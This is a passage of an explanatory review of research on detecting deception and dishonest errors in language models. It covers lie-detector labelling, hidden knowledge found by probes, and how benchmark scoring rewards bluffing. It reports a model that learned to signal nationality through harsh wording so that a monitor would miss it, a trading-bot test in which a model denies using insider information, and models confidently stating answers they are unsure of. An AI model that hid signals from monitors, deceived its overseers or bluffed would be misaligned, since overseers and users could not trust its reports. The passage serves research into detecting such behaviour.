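Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained on synthetic loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it used the summary to decide whether to lend. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which conveyed their nationality to the second copy without the monitor detecting it.

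The model may have worked out what the monitor would object to and chosen its words accordingly, or training may have left it with a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to be sure.

An experimenter could tell the model that no monitor will read the summary. If the model has a plan, it no longer needs the code and can mention nationality openly, but if it has only a reflex, it will probably keep criticising the same applicants. The experimenter could also tell it that the second copy will see each applicant's nationality anyway, or that the monitor now penalises harsh language. One changed answer would be weak evidence of a plan, since training might have tied the reflex to a cue such as the word "monitor". The evidence would be much better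 if the model adjusted sensibly to several changes that were not in its training.

Some evidence suggests that dishonesty learned in one area tends not to spread to others. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same effects on later behaviour as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to only a little dishonesty on unrelated matters.

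### Role-play and changed beliefs

The loan tests would work only if the model believed what the experimenter told it. It might instead treat the scenario as fiction, which is another of Smith and colleagues' obstacles. In one test that several studies have used, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha gets an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to trade on. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A model that says no has deceived the boss within the story. But the boss doesn't exist, and if the model is treating the story as fiction, it is no more trying to deceive someone than an actor who lies on stage is trying to fool the audience.

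One reply is that the distinction between playing a character and being one may not apply to language models, because the helpful assistant is itself a persona. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became real, as a decent human actor would. This is hard to test without creating real stakes.

How far a model commits to a role seems to depend on how it acquired the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They inserted a false claim that the character would have believed into the model's reply, for example that an aether transmits light, and then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 in-character answers, the model stood by such claims 14% of the time. More elaborate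 training, which also drew on a written account of the character's worldview, raised this to 62%. It also raised how often the model reasoned from the claims when answering related questions, from 35% to 70%. Prompting alone did little to change what the model internally represented as true.

The remaining obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was Gemini. When they instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it said it was Gemini once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest.

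They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because the "pretend" version was much easier to undo. But an obedient model might show the same difference. A message that ends a role-play cancels an instruction to pretend, but it has nothing to cancel if the model has simply been told that it is Qwen.

### Ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and conclude that they are useful but insufficient.

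The simplest approach is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and many schemes would involve them. Smith and colleagues object that researchers would still need to know what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain problems. Supporters reply that researchers can measure whether a model believes many plain facts, and that knowing when it contradicts its beliefs is useful whatever its motive. This reply seems right for facts like the poverty rate, but less so for a model's view of its own identity.

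A search for known falsehoods will also miss bullshit and some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

Researchers could instead take their labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, it is fairly clear that the model is being deceptive. But this method labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so it can't show whether a detector would catch those cases. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. They expect the labels to become less reliable if future models can do more of their reasoning silently or in encoded text.

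Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, typically by generating documents in which an invented fact is true and training the model on them. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible facts, so they must check whether the model believes the fact. That is the original problem again. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking, but they can choose a belief that affects other behaviour. For instance, a model that believes its user is a woman may use feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French.

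Researchers could also study models doing real work, where a coding agent's actions may contradict its reports, giving them evidence besides the model's statements. But natural cases have more possible explanations, and many may be reflexes that training happened to reward.

Finally, detectors developed on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody could confirm it without the missing examples. Results on easier problems are not very encouraging. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors trained to spot lies generalised poorly and in some cases barely beat models that had only been prompted to look for lies.

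Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that would need no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. The test's designers would have to make sure that the detector was not just picking up some feature of the game, such as which role each player had.

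### Which context counts

Suppose a model gives the poverty rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally but as 4.8% in a press statement. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that it lied. Some count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, while others require it to hold that belief in the context where it makes the statement.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if the model holds a contrary belief in the same context. They do this because a lie detector is meant to pick up a signal of lying, and there may be no such signal if the model believes what it says at the time. They give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which would not be lying if it had come to believe this or said it by reflex. They note that Wang and colleagues and Kretschmar and colleagues, who also tested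 lie detectors, accept a contrary belief from any context. Ren and colleagues' benchmark is similar, since it infers the model's belief from its answers to neutral questions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, choose one particular context as the standard. They ask the default assistant each question five times, with no incentive to lie, and treat its consistent answer as the model's belief. A model playing a flat-earther then lies when it says that the Earth is flat, even if the statement fits the character. They defend this on grounds of safety, because users see the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. Many existing probes did not reliably flag such statements.

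The choice changes the label in several of the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Contrary belief in any context is enough | Contrary belief needed in the same context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, told that it is Qwen, says so | lie | not a lie, if the prompt changed its belief |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | lie | lie only if it still believes the Earth is round while in character |
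| A model trained to say the sky is green does so by reflex | lie, if it believes otherwise elsewhere | not a lie |
| A model slips on an oddly worded question | lie, if it believes the right answer elsewhere | not a lie, if it judges the wrong answer correct at the time |
| A model notes the true figure in its reasoning, then writes a false one to mislead readers | lie | lie |

A detector that does not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen has therefore either missed a lie or correctly classified a sincere statement. The broader standard suits a developer who wants to catch false content that the model could have avoided. But it is a poor test of whether a model is hiding something, because it also counts slips and changed beliefs.

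The stricter standard is much harder to apply. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions describe a model's beliefs at one moment and don't specify how stable those beliefs should be during a conversation. A neutral answer given elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of what the model believes as it writes the press statement. Asking the model while it is writing the statement may not help either, because a model that is keeping up a lie will repeat it. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes testing circular, since researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie to show that a model believes the opposite of what it is saying. Their own test used models that reveal the hidden belief in their chain of thought, so it could not include lies that left no such trace.

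## Experiments on errors made despite having the knowledge

To show that a model made an error despite having the knowledge, experimenters first have to show that it can answer the question. Models differ in which questions they can answer, so Simhi and colleagues sort each model's errors separately. In 2024 they tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three small models with downloadable weights. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reused the method in *HACK* and added a measure of how certain the model was.

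### Sorting errors model by model

The questions come from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public collections of short factual questions. Each model sees three worked examples and then answers each question six times. For one answer it always takes the most probable next token, and the other five are sampled with some randomness. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference answer, and as not knowing it if none do. The experimenters set aside the questions with one to five matches, which make up less than 6% of the total. On TriviaQA, Llama was right all six times on 66% of the questions and wrong all six times on 31%.

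Next, the researchers take the questions a model knows the answers to and change the text around them. If the model now gets a question wrong, it has made an error despite having the knowledge. The mildest change adds an instruction to be accurate. Another words the request as a hesitant user would. A third adds a story, with typos, about a weak student called Bob who only has to pass a test. The 2025 experiments added prompts like those real users write, which human annotators rated as neutral.

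Llama normally answers that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. When the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". A similar instruction led Mistral to change its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. With these harmless prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they knew the answers to. A harsher setting from 2024, which put three wrong answers to other questions in the prompt, raised this to between 11% and 24%.

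Some of these errors may have little to do with the new wording. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting it right six times in a row, and it will then fail one retest in ten even if the prompt stays the same. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. The errors still count as made despite knowledge, but their rates don't measure the effect of wording alone.

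The label "not knowing" is less reliable because it is based on six failures under a single prompt. Kim and colleagues tried about ten rewordings of each question that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had got wrong. The models answered 62% of these questions correctly at least once, never answered 36% correctly, and expressed doubt on the remaining 2%. More rewordings could only shrink that 36%, so it is an upper limit on the share of these questions whose answers the models don't know.

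Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes. They averaged the activations at the end of correct answers (F) and at the end of wrong ones (H), and then shifted the activations for a new question (E) from the wrong average towards the correct one:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the push. The vector comes from other questions, so it can't supply a fact the model lacks, but it might help the model use one it has. Simhi and colleagues report that steering corrected up to 22% of the errors despite knowledge and under 8% of the errors from not knowing. In their 2024 experiments, telling the model to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but no more than about 3% of the others. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested seven methods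 that rely on a model's uncertainty. On average, these methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 4% of those that no rewording had fixed.

The two groups of errors respond differently to steering, which is good evidence that the sorting reflects a real difference between them. It is weaker evidence about any single answer. Steering failed to correct roughly four-fifths of the errors made despite knowledge, so a failure on one question is little evidence about whether the model knows the answer. Steering also corrected a few answers that the models supposedly did not know. Some of those labels may be wrong, or steering may have produced some lucky guesses.

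Even when two models had knowledge of the same facts, they rarely got the same questions wrong. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), pairs of models scored between 0.09 and 0.16. Questions that one model gets wrong despite having the knowledge are therefore a poor test of another model.

### Adding certainty

The 2025 scheme sorts wrong answers into four categories, by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the one it gave. In the examples here, a hypothetical model has just given the 2020 US poverty rate as 4.8% instead of 11.4%.

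| Cell | Knows the answer? | Certain? | In the poverty example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment | yes | yes | The model usually answers 11.4%, but this prompt makes 4.8% by far the most probable answer |
| Hesitation | yes | no | The model usually answers 11.4%, and under this prompt 4.8% narrowly beats it |
| Uninformed guess | no | yes | The model never answers 11.4% and gives 4.8% a high probability |
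| Informed hedging | no | no | The model never answers 11.4% and gives many figures a similar probability |

"Certain" describes the model's probabilities, not its wording. The experimenters used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. They computed semantic entropy by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability was spread over the groups. An answer in the "informed hedging" cell may therefore be worded as a flat statement of fact, which would make it a bluff. An "uninformed guess" may be a sincere mistake that the model learned in training.

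For each measure of certainty, the experimenters chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge then counted as certain. These percentages are shares of the errors made despite knowledge, not of all errors or all answers. If a model wrongly answers 10% of the questions it knows the answers to, it makes certain errors on only about 1% to 4% of the questions it knows. The share also depends on the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40% by first-token probability but 20% by semantic entropy.

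These high-certainty errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Between different sets of ordinary prompts, Mistral's high-certainty errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random samples of its errors of the same size. Instruction training seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors despite knowledge had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-trained version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Tools that detect errors by their low certainty will tend to miss these.

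### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Simhi and colleagues can only credit a model with an answer that it produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether models also hold correct answers that they hardly ever produce. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a question, a list of possible answers and some method of scoring them, they compute:

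K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

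The researchers tested instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

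The three external scores were the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on the model's activations as it processed other questions with right and wrong answers.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

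| Possible answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

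Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Gemma would usually write "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so by this definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly. However, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, both below 0.5. A perfect K shows that the answers are in the right order, but it doesn't show that anything in the model marks the right one as true.

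The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small mainly because the model was fairly good at judging answers when asked whether they were true, even though it was much worse at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. The same method would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

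### How much of the gap comes from the probe

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways in which a probe can disagree with a model's output. It questions whether such disagreement is a sign that the model "knows" one thing and says another, as is often assumed. The paper compares probes with the outputs of GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), both already old models at the time.

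In confabulation, the output is wrong with high confidence and the probe's confidence is low. In "deception", both have high confidence, but the output is wrong and the probe is right. The paper puts the word in quotation marks and states that it makes no claim about the model's intentions. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output is more accurate on others.

Confabulation can make a probe seem more informative than it is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90% probability when the right answer is "no", while the probe gives "no" 52%. The probe is scored as correct, even though 52% is close to a guess. Its advantage over the model is better calibration, meaning its probabilities are closer to how often it is right.

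Liu and colleagues found that better calibration explained much of the probes' advantage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probes were right about 63% of the time and the outputs 62%. On science questions, the probes led by 3 to 5 percentage points. On both sets, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other confidently. Averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the outputs contained information that the probes did not capture.

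The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's outputs were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe reached 71%. Many of the disagreements fell into the "deception" category. But the probe had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the model had received none. When the experimenters trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on CREAK by 4 points. They also think a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK results substantially. By this measure, a model that hasn't been trained on a task and doesn't know how to respond to it can look like one that is hiding the answer.

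Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case of this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Only half did, but the model said yes every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

The model's output scores contained most of the same information. Before it answers, the model gives "YES" and "NO" a score each. "YES" scored higher on every question, but its lead was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. With Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output scores'. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already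 in the output probabilities but is obscured by a badly placed threshold.

That conclusion is too broad if it is meant to cover Gekhman and colleagues' result. K depends only on the order of the answers to a single question, so raising all their scores by the same amount doesn't change it, and poor calibration need not change the order either. The probe also beat the model's own probability of "True", which is the external score closest to the lead of "YES" over "NO". Liu and colleagues' point about training still applies. Gekhman and colleagues' probe was trained on labelled examples, while the external scores used none, so some of the 40% may come from training on the task.

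Probes can also detect how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. On factual questions, the other models' activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models tested, apparently because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. They gave none on mathematics. Sensitivity to difficulty is a serious problem for studies that compare answers to different questions, but K avoids it by comparing answers to the same question.

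### Results from stronger models

The experiments of 2024 and 2025 used small models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). No exact replication on a leading model seems to exist, partly because companies don't release the activations that steering and probing require. The closest study is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which used only model outputs. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were released in the second half of 2025.

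One experiment tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, it was shown the passage up to the point where the fact appears and had to supply the missing name or date. To test whether it could recall the fact, it was asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the passage, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly in most of its attempts.

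GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Missing one of the four questions counted as a failure to recall the fact, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family had stored far more facts than smaller ones, but recall failures made up a larger share of their remaining failures.

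Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. The gap in recall was larger. The model directly recalled 85% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63% of those from obscure ones. Models also did worse on reverse questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers.

Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect, which seems to conflict with Simhi and colleagues' work. But Simhi and colleagues mostly changed the instructions around a question, not the question itself. The experiments also measured different things. If a new phrasing makes a model lose some correct answers and gain as many others, its overall score stays the same. Simhi and colleagues started with questions that the model always got right, so they could observe only losses.

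*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that a Claude model made errors despite having the relevant knowledge. The model had to choose between two scientists, and separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong one and the fact that fitted the right one. It answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These errors made up 61% of all its errors on the task. For each model tested, at most 5.5% of errors came from cases where it got both facts wrong. The task also requires the model to combine two facts, so some of the errors may be failures of reasoning rather than recall.

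Training can make stored facts easier to recall. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model for the correct answers it occasionally produces makes it give those answers reliably, without adding new knowledge. The method requires the model to produce the right answer sometimes, so it may not help with answers like "Volvo Buses" that never appear in 1,000 attempts.

### Why these errors are not evidence of a motive

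A model that knows an answer can still get it wrong by starting on the wrong name, which it then tends to finish. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took 16 models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters, supplied the first token of the correct answer, and let each model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of more than one token, depending on the model.

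The correct first token is also a hint, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. Both kinds of token changed the model's answer about equally often, but the model continued with more confidence after the correct one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The preference is real but modest, so guessing from the hint probably accounts for some of the corrections. Even without a hint, Llama 3.1 8B reached the correct answer at least once in 16 reasoning attempts for 77% of the errors that the first token had fixed.

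This mechanism can produce errors without any motive to mislead, and the other results don't suggest such a motive. Deliberate concealment wouldn't obviously explain why errors are more common on obscure facts, or why some appear only when the question is reversed. The small Qwen model's tendency to say yes was already present in a version without assistant training, so it didn't come from learning to please users. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, the story about Bob came closest to giving the model an excuse for wrong answers. It raised the error rate by at most 3.3 percentage points compared with ordinary prompts, and typos in the story could explain some of that increase.

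Simhi and colleagues, following *Truthful AI*, call errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge "dishonest". These errors are dishonest only in the weak sense that the model's answer differs from what it knows. None of these experiments varied what the model or anyone else stood to gain from a false belief, so they could not have produced evidence of strategic deception.

Even the thin sense may be too strong for some cases. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads the model's activations while the model processes a candidate answer supplied to it. The probe can therefore show that Gemma favours "Volvo Buses" when given the name, but not that Gemma represented the name in any form while generating "BMW". People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and nobody would call their earlier failure to recall it a misreport. By the same-context standard that Cooney and colleagues use,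 an answer like "BMW" might not be a misreport either.

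## Confident answers when the model registers that it does not know

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such answers to the plausible bluffs that students write in exams because a blank answer scores nothing.

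DeepSeek presumably didn't know the correct date, so its error differs from a wrong answer about a fact that a model knows. The error counts as a bluff only if the model's internal state indicated that it didn't know. DeepSeek gave three different dates, which suggests that it had no settled answer but doesn't show whether it registered this.

### Why guessing pays

A model trained only to predict text will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate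 that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance, however unlikely it is to be right. If a model assigns a 9% chance to the poverty rate having been 4.8%, giving that answer earns it 0.09 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

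Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state this rule in the question. The number t is the confidence above which answering becomes worthwhile. If c is the chance that the model's answer is right, its expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 50% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model does better to abstain and score 0.

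| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Expected score at 9% confidence | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.64 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.1 | −4 | −1 |

The arithmetic shows what a test-taker should do to get a high score, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause real models to bluff. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods.

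Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrated such a choice with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 short factual questions, this method lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with one point deducted per error, the method raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.21. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score.

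The experimenters then told the models how they would score each answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, so they have some control over when they answer. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had declined every question. These scores can't distinguish a model that overestimates its chances of being right from one that is bluffing, meaning that it registers low confidence and answers anyway.

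### How often recent models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a net score, which is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

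Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got only about 59% of the questions right but just 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Ranking by accuracy would put Fable first, and Kalai and colleagues object to the incentive this kind of ranking creates.

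Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Anthropic's results for an earlier model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, on a set of difficult questions. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

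None of these rates measures bluffing, because a wrong answer may be a sincere mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 addresses bluffing more directly, reporting "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invents facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall.

### Signals that a model lacks the answer

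Calibration studies gave early evidence that models contain information about the limits of their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) for the finding that a model's answers to questions and its activations both help predict whether what it says is correct. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After GPT-4 had learned to predict text, the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

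Users don't normally see these probabilities. When the software picks one date from hundreds of unlikely ones, it prints only the date, so a model has to learn to express doubt.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that a model could use to tell whether it knows about something. They asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of these features worked for all four kinds of name. For example, a known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name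 feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

The features also affected what the models did. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown name" feature, it declined to answer nearly all of them. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. The chat model normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known name" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

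The researchers had found these features in a version of Gemma without chat training, which suggests that the later training taught the model to decline to answer by using a signal it already had. The features had much less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the smaller model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed its answers only slightly.

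A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also took only the questions that a chat model had tried to answer, and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Of these results, this one is the closest to a bluff, because the feature tends to be more active before a wrong answer and the model answers anyway. But when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the feature was stronger before the right answer about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence about any single reply.

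### Errors that resemble knowledge from the inside

A model may also be wrong with little internal warning signal. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because its training text so often mentions Obama and Chicago together. Given the same prompt about Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, it may write "Portland" despite having almost no information about her.

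Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these two kinds of error. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name of the person or thing in the question to the point where the model writes its answer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, because the error then depended on something the model had learned about the name. They called the rest "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

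The usual detection methods worked well only on the unassociated errors. These are the results for Llama:

| Method | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Training a model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate on questions that produced them rose to only 33%.

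Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Their sorting method partly builds in this result, because it selects errors that depend on the name much as correct recall does. As a check, they disrupted the model's activations at the name and at the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting, and associated errors still resembled correct answers. But the cut-off was the average for correct answers, so the associated errors are a rather extreme group, and milder cases may be easier to detect. Both models are also small.

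*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict them. It reports that simple directions in a model's activations separate recall that is about to succeed from recall that is about to fail, and that this separation mostly holds when the context changes. The two findings may be compatible, because a test that pools all errors can score well while missing the associated ones if most errors are unassociated, as 84% of Llama's were in Cheang and colleagues' data.

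If Cheang and colleagues are right, most associated errors are closer to sincere mistakes than to bluffs. The model has in effect learned the wrong answer, and little in its internal state indicates a gap in its knowledge. These errors are more common on familiar subjects. For the most popular names, they made up 14% of Llama's answers and about 29% of its errors. Ferrando and colleagues' "known name" feature would not obviously help detect them, because Obama is a known name whichever fact the user asks for.

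### When overstated confidence is a misreport

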